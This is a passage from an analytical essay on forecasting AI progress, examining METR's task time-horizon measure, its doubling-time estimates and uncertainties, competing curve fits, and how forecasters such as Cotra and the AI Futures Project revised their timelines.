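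On the third chart, noise is the main obstacle, because growth rates scatter much more than levels do. A rough calculation shows how much data a forecaster needs to detect a change. Suppose growth slows in the middle of a record of m years, and the forecaster compares the average growth rate in the two halves. If yearly shocks are permanent and have a standard deviation of K, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2K/√m. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

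m ≈ 31 · (K/Δ)²

The table applies this to four of the cost records from Lafond and colleagues, assuming the rate of improvement halves. The last column repeats the calculation for temporary shocks around two straight lines.

| Record | Yearly fall in cost (log) | Volatility K | Years needed if shocks are permanent | Years needed if shocks are temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal electricity | 4.9% | 2.2% | 25 | 8 |
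| Transistors | 49.8% | 24.0% | 29 | 9 |
| Solar modules | 12.1% | 15.3% | 200 | 17 |
| Primary aluminium | 2.2% | 8.0% | 1,660 | 34 |

Half of each period has to come after the slowdown. For transistors with permanent shocks, that means waiting about 15 years to confirm that the rate of progress has halved. The figures understate the time needed, because they assume that the forecaster knows the volatility and the year of the change. Searching for the year makes false alarms more likely, so the evidence has to be stronger. A gradual bend, such as the first part of an S-curve, is harder to detect than a sudden halving.

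A hindcast is a better test than comparing fits to the whole record, but it tests a growth law only over the period held back. For example, von Foerster's hyperbola would have passed a three-decade hindcast.

Data on the causes of growth can give an earlier warning of a slowdown. If Wright's law describes a real effect of production on cost, slower growth in production should make cost fall more slowly, and production data are often less noisy than cost data. For solar modules, the formula for permanent shocks implies that detecting a halving in the growth of cumulative production takes about 22 years of data, compared with 200 years for a halving of the price trend.

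## How fast is the length of tasks that AI can complete growing?

The non-profit METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs for them. AI forecasters often cite its record, which starts only in 2019, but the length had doubled about a dozen times by the end of 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated a doubling time of about seven months. Later estimates are mostly between three and four and a half months.

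### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the average on a logarithmic scale). The professionals have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

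Each AI system attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length h gives p = 1/2. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other probability:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

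For 80% reliability, the horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, this is a tenth of h. The 99% horizon would be about 1/2,100 of h, so a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

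A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with this horizon does not necessarily have an even chance of completing each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI system with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

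Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so further attempts at the same task add little information. The bootstrap METR uses to calculate its uncertainty intervals allows for this by randomly drawing families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

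Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, using the systems that were the best available when they came out. Like Koh and Magee's curves, the trend therefore describes record-setters rather than typical products.

### From seven months to under four

The doubling time has fallen with almost every update, but newer systems explain only part of the fall. The table separates the changes. Its figures come from METR (2026), except for the first row, which uses the historical doubling time of about 210 days from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). This matches METR's original figure of seven months.

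| Estimate | Doubling time, with 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, systems since 2019 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Same tasks, with systems released up to November 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| Same tasks, only systems since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Expanded task set, only systems since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Expanded task set, only systems since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

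The 131-day doubling time is the well-known 4.3-month figure from METR's January 2026 update. It is 79 days shorter than the original estimate. New systems account for about 14 days of that difference, the later start date for 31, and the new tasks for 34.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days with the new tasks. METR calculated this by combining its new estimates with the old ones for the three earliest systems, which it had not retested. The line fitted slightly less well than before. The new tasks thus moved some of the measured growth from the early years to the later ones, and a forecaster sees a faster trend only by starting in 2023 or later.

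METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11% respectively. The number of doublings measured between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025 rose from 5.7 to 6.5. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but comparisons of the two programs suggest this had a small effect.

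The new doubling time is inside the old interval, but this is weaker support than it seems because, as METR explains, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the trend is slightly different.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its headline figure, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), is a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which means tenfold growth a year. Faisal adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

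Faisal doesn't give the start date for the 3.6-month doubling time, so it isn't clear whether growth has accelerated. The figure is shorter than the 4.3 months for systems since 2023 but longer than the 2.9 months for systems since 2024. The update changed the systems and also added longer, more open-ended tasks, so either could have affected the figure. At 110 days, the new figure is within the January interval of 107 to 161 days, so by itself it is not evidence that the pace changed.

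Other measurements support rapid growth, at least in programming. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to another set of tasks and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

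### How uncertain is a 12-hour horizon?

The horizons themselves are much less certain than the growth rate. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. This interval spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It now labels any horizon above 16 hours on this task set as unreliable.

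In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. The table summarises the results for recent systems.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
| Leaving out tasks available to the public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
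| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |

The shape of the curve matters because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so they make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. To demonstrate this, the note changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered data describe a better system than the real Opus 4.6, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

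A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect because it penalised steep slopes. Correcting it on 3 March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

A handful of tasks can also change a horizon considerably. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and the scores looked legitimate. The note therefore presents the drop as an example of how noisy the measure is when so few tasks are hard enough to be informative.

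The note estimates that 80% of the times from individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would make the best systems' horizons too long. To estimate the effect, the researchers added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. This rough extrapolation suggested that removing the noise would shorten horizons by about 30%. A simpler test, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by only 10–15%.

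Even the larger of these corrections changes the trend only modestly. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 35% shorter, the difference would be 0.6 doublings, or less than three months of progress. The measured horizon doubled about 7.7 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so a growth rate calculated from those two systems alone would fall by only 8%.

### Why the growth rate survives errors in the human times

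*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) also found that the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The reanalysis treated the human times as uncertain and included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

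If every human time is wrong by the same factor of 2.3, the whole line shifts by 1.2 doublings and its slope stays the same, as with a change of unit. The slope changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose the times for one-minute tasks are correct, the error grows steadily with length on the logarithmic scale, and 16-hour tasks should really count as 32 hours. The shortest and longest of these tasks would then be 10.9 doublings apart instead of 9.9, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the measured one, or 3.9 months instead of 4.3.

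Counting experts' failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If some experts fail a task, it is harder than the successful experts' times suggest, so its recorded length is too short. In its March note, METR suspected that the longest times were too long, which would call for the opposite correction. The two corrections may partly cancel, but neither analysis establishes the net effect.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, the experts' times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong.

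### Is every doubling an equal step?

An accurate time horizon can still be a poor scale for capability. Increases from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold, so they cover the same distance on METR's chart, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the first increase is much easier for AI systems.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with item-response theory, a statistical method behind many standardised tests, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system from the same results. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the slope vary and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed.

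They checked the new curves by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their two methods scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals.

This matters for the trend since 2023 because the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. About three of the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 were in the flat range, so it would be wrong to infer that each of those required as much improvement as a later doubling.

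However, the chart may show progress in ability better than this suggests. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat range, so its published numbers may be closer to a measure of ability than of hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they argue that in that case the numbers should not be called time horizons.

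The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI has equal steps, as a thermometer has equal degrees, so claims of exponential progress in capability rest on a scale whose units may vary in size. This objection is strong against claims about intelligence in general, but it has less force against claims about how long a software task an AI system can handle, because hours of human work are meaningful on their own.

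The scale becomes harder to interpret as tasks get longer. METR's January set contains nothing over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relationship between time and difficulty. Cotra doubts that many tasks are very long in METR's sense, which treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a program for an hour is hard to split among several people, but a software project that would take one person a month usually divides into parts. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a system with a horizon of a few weeks could already complete many of them. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole.

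### Does real research work follow the same trend?

The strongest challenge to the record comes from data on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. It found that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

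Naam also compared the internal figures with the best system available on 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he estimated at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend. He attributes the difference to task selection, since benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real work is messy.

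METR largely agrees that real work is harder. It reports on its method page that AI systems in the original study did worse on messier tasks, and also when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the November update, it asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

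A gap in level does not by itself contradict METR's growth rate. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means that real work stays about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels. Naam's stronger claim, that the rates differ, depends on several assumptions.

Naam got his benchmark figure of 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons, rather than from METR's tests. He lists doubts about the index among the objections to his argument. The figure is hard to reconcile with the working week that Faisal reports for the 50% horizon, because with a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours gives an 80% horizon of only four hours. A better curve might double that to eight hours, as some did for Opus 4.6. A horizon of four to eight hours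 would still be much longer than OpenAI's 12 minutes, but by a factor of 20 to 40 instead of 133.

The 80% threshold also makes the comparison sensitive to impossible tasks, another objection on Naam's list. People may give an AI agent a task that is missing information or has no solution. If a fraction q of tasks is impossible and the success rate on the rest is p, the overall success rate is (1 − q) · p. With a slope of 0.6 and one impossible task in ten, the 50% horizon falls by 31%, but the 80% horizon falls by more than two-thirds. If one task in five is impossible, there is no 80% horizon. A share of about 17.5% would produce the whole 33-fold gap. Companies could test this explanation, because it implies that success on even the shortest tasks would level off at around 82%.

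OpenAI's data look less like a slowdown at 50% reliability. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Under METR's formula, that increase implies a doubling time of 2.8 months if the slope is 0.6, or 4.6 months if the slope is 1. Both are close to METR's recent estimates. Naam's comparison covers June to October and uses 80% reliability, so most of the gain may have come before June, or the 80% horizon may be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

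Measuring a horizon for everyday work also requires that how long a task takes humans be a good predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that it is for METR's software tasks, but they cite research by Mertens and colleagues that found it predicts poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When success barely depends on task length, the curve relating the two is nearly flat, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot. This weakens both attempts to extend METR's trend to all work and conclusions from a short internal horizon.

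Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data he used. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn of 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the company's pace of AI progress. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's so the two can be compared directly.

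## How much do AI forecast dates depend on the doubling time, the starting value and the curve?

The table shows when an AI system would have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A work-year is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings away. The dates are calculated by extending the trend and are not a forecast, because METR's January task set has no tasks close to a work-year long.

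| Doubling time | Work-year reached, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | Shift if the starting value is wrong by a factor of 2.3 | Work-year reached, starting from 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | after 52 months, in June 2030 | 8 months | after 40 months, in March 2030 |
| 4.3 months | after 32 months, in October 2028 | 5 months | after 24 months, in November 2028 |
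| 3.6 months | after 27 months, in May 2028 | 4 months | after 20 months, in July 2028 |

The doubling time has the largest effect on the forecast date. Replacing METR's original doubling time of seven months with the latest one of 3.6 months brings the date forward by 25 months. Changing the human times by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler used as a plausible error, moves the date by only four to eight months.

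The last column starts from METR's November update and treats the working week that Faisal reports for recent systems as 40 hours. Growth from 12 to 40 hours in nine months means a doubling about every five months. That is slower than either recent estimate, but the 12-hour figure is too uncertain to show that progress slowed.

If the forecaster measures the rate from the first and last systems, an error in Opus 4.6's horizon alone changes the forecast date more than an error that shifts every system's horizon. The horizon doubled every 4.6 months between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6. At that rate, it would reach a work-year in 34 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.2 hours, the doubling time would be 5.4 months and the horizon would take 46 months to reach a work-year.

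The starting value also matters more when people disagree about what to measure. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's systems have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on the company's own research work. Reaching a work-year from there would take 13.3 doublings, which is four years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost eight at seven months.

### Four curves through the same points

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares that assumption with three alternatives. Like Nguyen and Fithian's study, it estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then fits four curves to ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve, which has a ceiling.

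All four curves are about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The 125-year target comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has used it for AI that can fully automate programming.

| Curve for ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
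|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The dates forecast by the straight line and the quadratic curve differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by 31 months for 125-year tasks. The 31-month gap is wider than the whole 95% interval around the straight-line date. The reanalysis acknowledges that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

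The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's. But at that rate, a horizon starting at 12 hours would reach one working month (167 hours) in mid-2027, 15 months earlier than the date in the table. Since the rates are nearly equal, the difference has to come from the starting value or the target. Counting a month as 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours would explain nine of the 15 months.

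The data constrain the curve's shape a little. The fitted power law bends upwards, which is evidence against a gradual slowdown of that form, although the S-curve remains possible. In the hyperbolic fit, the estimated date of infinite ability barely moved from the prior, so the data gave almost no information about that date.

A commenter from METR objected that including the older systems, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the four curves were refitted with those systems, they again had similar scores. The refit also showed a bend around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve follows well.

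The starting value also depends on what 80% reliability means, which is disputed. An 80% horizon can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. Using it delays both straight-line dates by 20 months, but the quadratic dates by only 10 or 11 months, because faster growth makes up the difference sooner.

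The size of that correction is disputed. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 110 minutes under the average-difficulty definition and 5 minutes under the random-task definition, while METR's figure is 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition but got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis counts errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in task difficulty.

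### The plateau forecast of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for an S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month peaks, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling of this one is roughly twice the best horizons of mid-2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The implied ceiling is between three and four hours.

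Opus 4.5 had already passed this ceiling. METR published its horizon of about five hours on 19 December 2025, but the system is not among the 15 in the fit. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours came out eleven days after the paper. METR's new task set explains some of the difference, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a similar correction would raise the ceiling only to five or six hours, about a seventh of a working week.

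The logistic curve had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. They minimised squared errors in the horizons, so the few longest horizons dominated the fit. By that measure the logistic curve had an error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so its fit did not minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. METR's reason for rejecting logistic fits also applies here. When growth has not visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

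Their more elaborate model has held up somewhat better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning (the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering). The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the basic model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens.

Extending the old seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours for that July. If the basic model had nearly levelled off by then, the remaining growth in reasoning could at most double the total, to about 14 hours. The horizons reported in November are well above both estimates.

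The theory behind the model is of more lasting interest. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. In the middle phase, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points. It should therefore fall each time a component passes its inflection point, unless a new component arrives. The measured doubling time shortened after 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning as a new component. Ge and colleagues leave it to specialists to judge whether research will produce another.

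### How Cotra's forecast changed in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied just under 20 hours, and she added a little because growth might have sped up.

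Two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, already half her median forecast for December. On 5 March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

Her higher starting value accounts for about a third of the revision on a logarithmic scale, and a faster rate accounts for the rest. Her January median implied a doubling time of nearly six months. At that rate, 12 hours in February would grow to about 40 hours in December. Reaching 100 hours by then requires a doubling time of three to three and a half months.

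If recent systems have a horizon of about 40 hours, the result so far is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She had raised her forecast by a factor of four because of one surprising and very uncertain measurement. METR has changed its tasks since then, so this comparison is only a rough check.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier without relying on a new doubling time for METR's horizons. Its main forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even its most optimistic forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group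 now expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The main reason for the new forecast was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR's 3.6-month doubling time came out ten days after the new forecast.

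They then calculated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
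| Keep only those runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method uses the recent faster pace but assumes no further acceleration, so it shows how much of the change comes from the rate alone. The full model gives a date five to seven months earlier because most of its remaining runs start from a higher level of research taste, and in all of them automation keeps speeding up the research. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because this ruled out many of the fastest runs.

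The forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is hard for outsiders to check. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the few points in the public chart behind the estimate. A one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. Doubling the old rate would cut a two-year wait to 12 months, while 1.63 times the old rate would cut it to about 15 months.

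Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a similar conclusion. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument and the AI Futures Project's both rely on METR's assessment, so they are not independent evidence.

Whether the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted progress too early or too late depends on the measure. A reader replying to tdo in August 2025 pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. METR's figure of 42 minutes, probably for Opus 4.5, is two and a half doublings lower. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up of research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

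### A rate that changed within the record

OpenAI's pretraining loss is an example of a trend whose growth rate changed. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code.

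*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and eight months at the new one. A single line through the first and last models would give a little over two years, although the loss never fell at that rate for long.

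Such dates have a practical use because Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits for the loss. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the next limit were 0.1 away, safety researchers might have four years or less than one year to prepare, depending on the forecast.

Which rate to use depends on the cause of the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast months made up for the slow years, and the average over the whole record, roughly 0.045 a year, may be the best guide. If AI is now speeding up the research itself, the new rate is a better guide and may be too low.

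The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into pieces. That change would not by itself explain a break two years later. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

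A real break in the loss may not show up in what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's horizon doubled about six times in that period, mostly because of later training stages that the loss does not include. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about what the loss leaves out, but publishes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

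The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. The loss broke its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and the MCI (an index described in METR's November update) did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the text they write while working on a problem. Neither index would have supported applying the sevenfold change in the loss to time horizons.

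### The recent rate or the long-run rate?

The main argument for using the recent rate is that companies changed how they build AI. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. If those developments caused them, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are poor evidence of how fast today's systems improve, just as mechanical calculators were poor evidence of how fast computers would improve after 1945. A 40% faster rate shortens a doubling time of seven months to five, and a 90% faster rate shortens it to 3.7.

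Reinforcement learning can also be a reason to forecast with the long-run rate. It at first used a small share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, if the speed-up shortened the doubling time from seven months to three and a half for two years, the horizon would end up about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate afterwards would be unchanged.

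There is some evidence that the acceleration is limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted that index best. Systems get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Someone forecasting the progress of programming agents can reasonably give this result less weight than someone forecasting AI progress in general.

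Statistics alone will not settle whether to use the long-run or the recent rate. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts improved with longer records, which favours the long-run rate, but those records were short and most had no obvious break in trend. The recent rate is based on few systems, and forecasters chose its starting year after seeing the data. METR has used the January task set to re-estimate only 14 of the 33 systems in its original record, which leaves little data for testing whether the recent rate should be measured from 2023, 2024 or some other year.

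For a near target, the recent rate is the safer choice, because even a temporary speed-up may last long enough to reach it. For a distant one, the forecaster also has to estimate how long the speed-up will last. Averaging the two rates avoids that estimate, but the date then depends on whether doubling times or growth rates are averaged. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, averaging the doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months puts the work-year 30 months away, while averaging the corresponding growth rates puts it 27 months away.

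A forecast is clearer if it states when the fast period ends. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until November 2027 and every seven months after that, it reaches a work-year in March 2029. That is eight months later than if the fast rate had continued and a year earlier than if the seven-month rate had applied from the start. Each extra month of fast growth before the target brings the date forward by almost a month.
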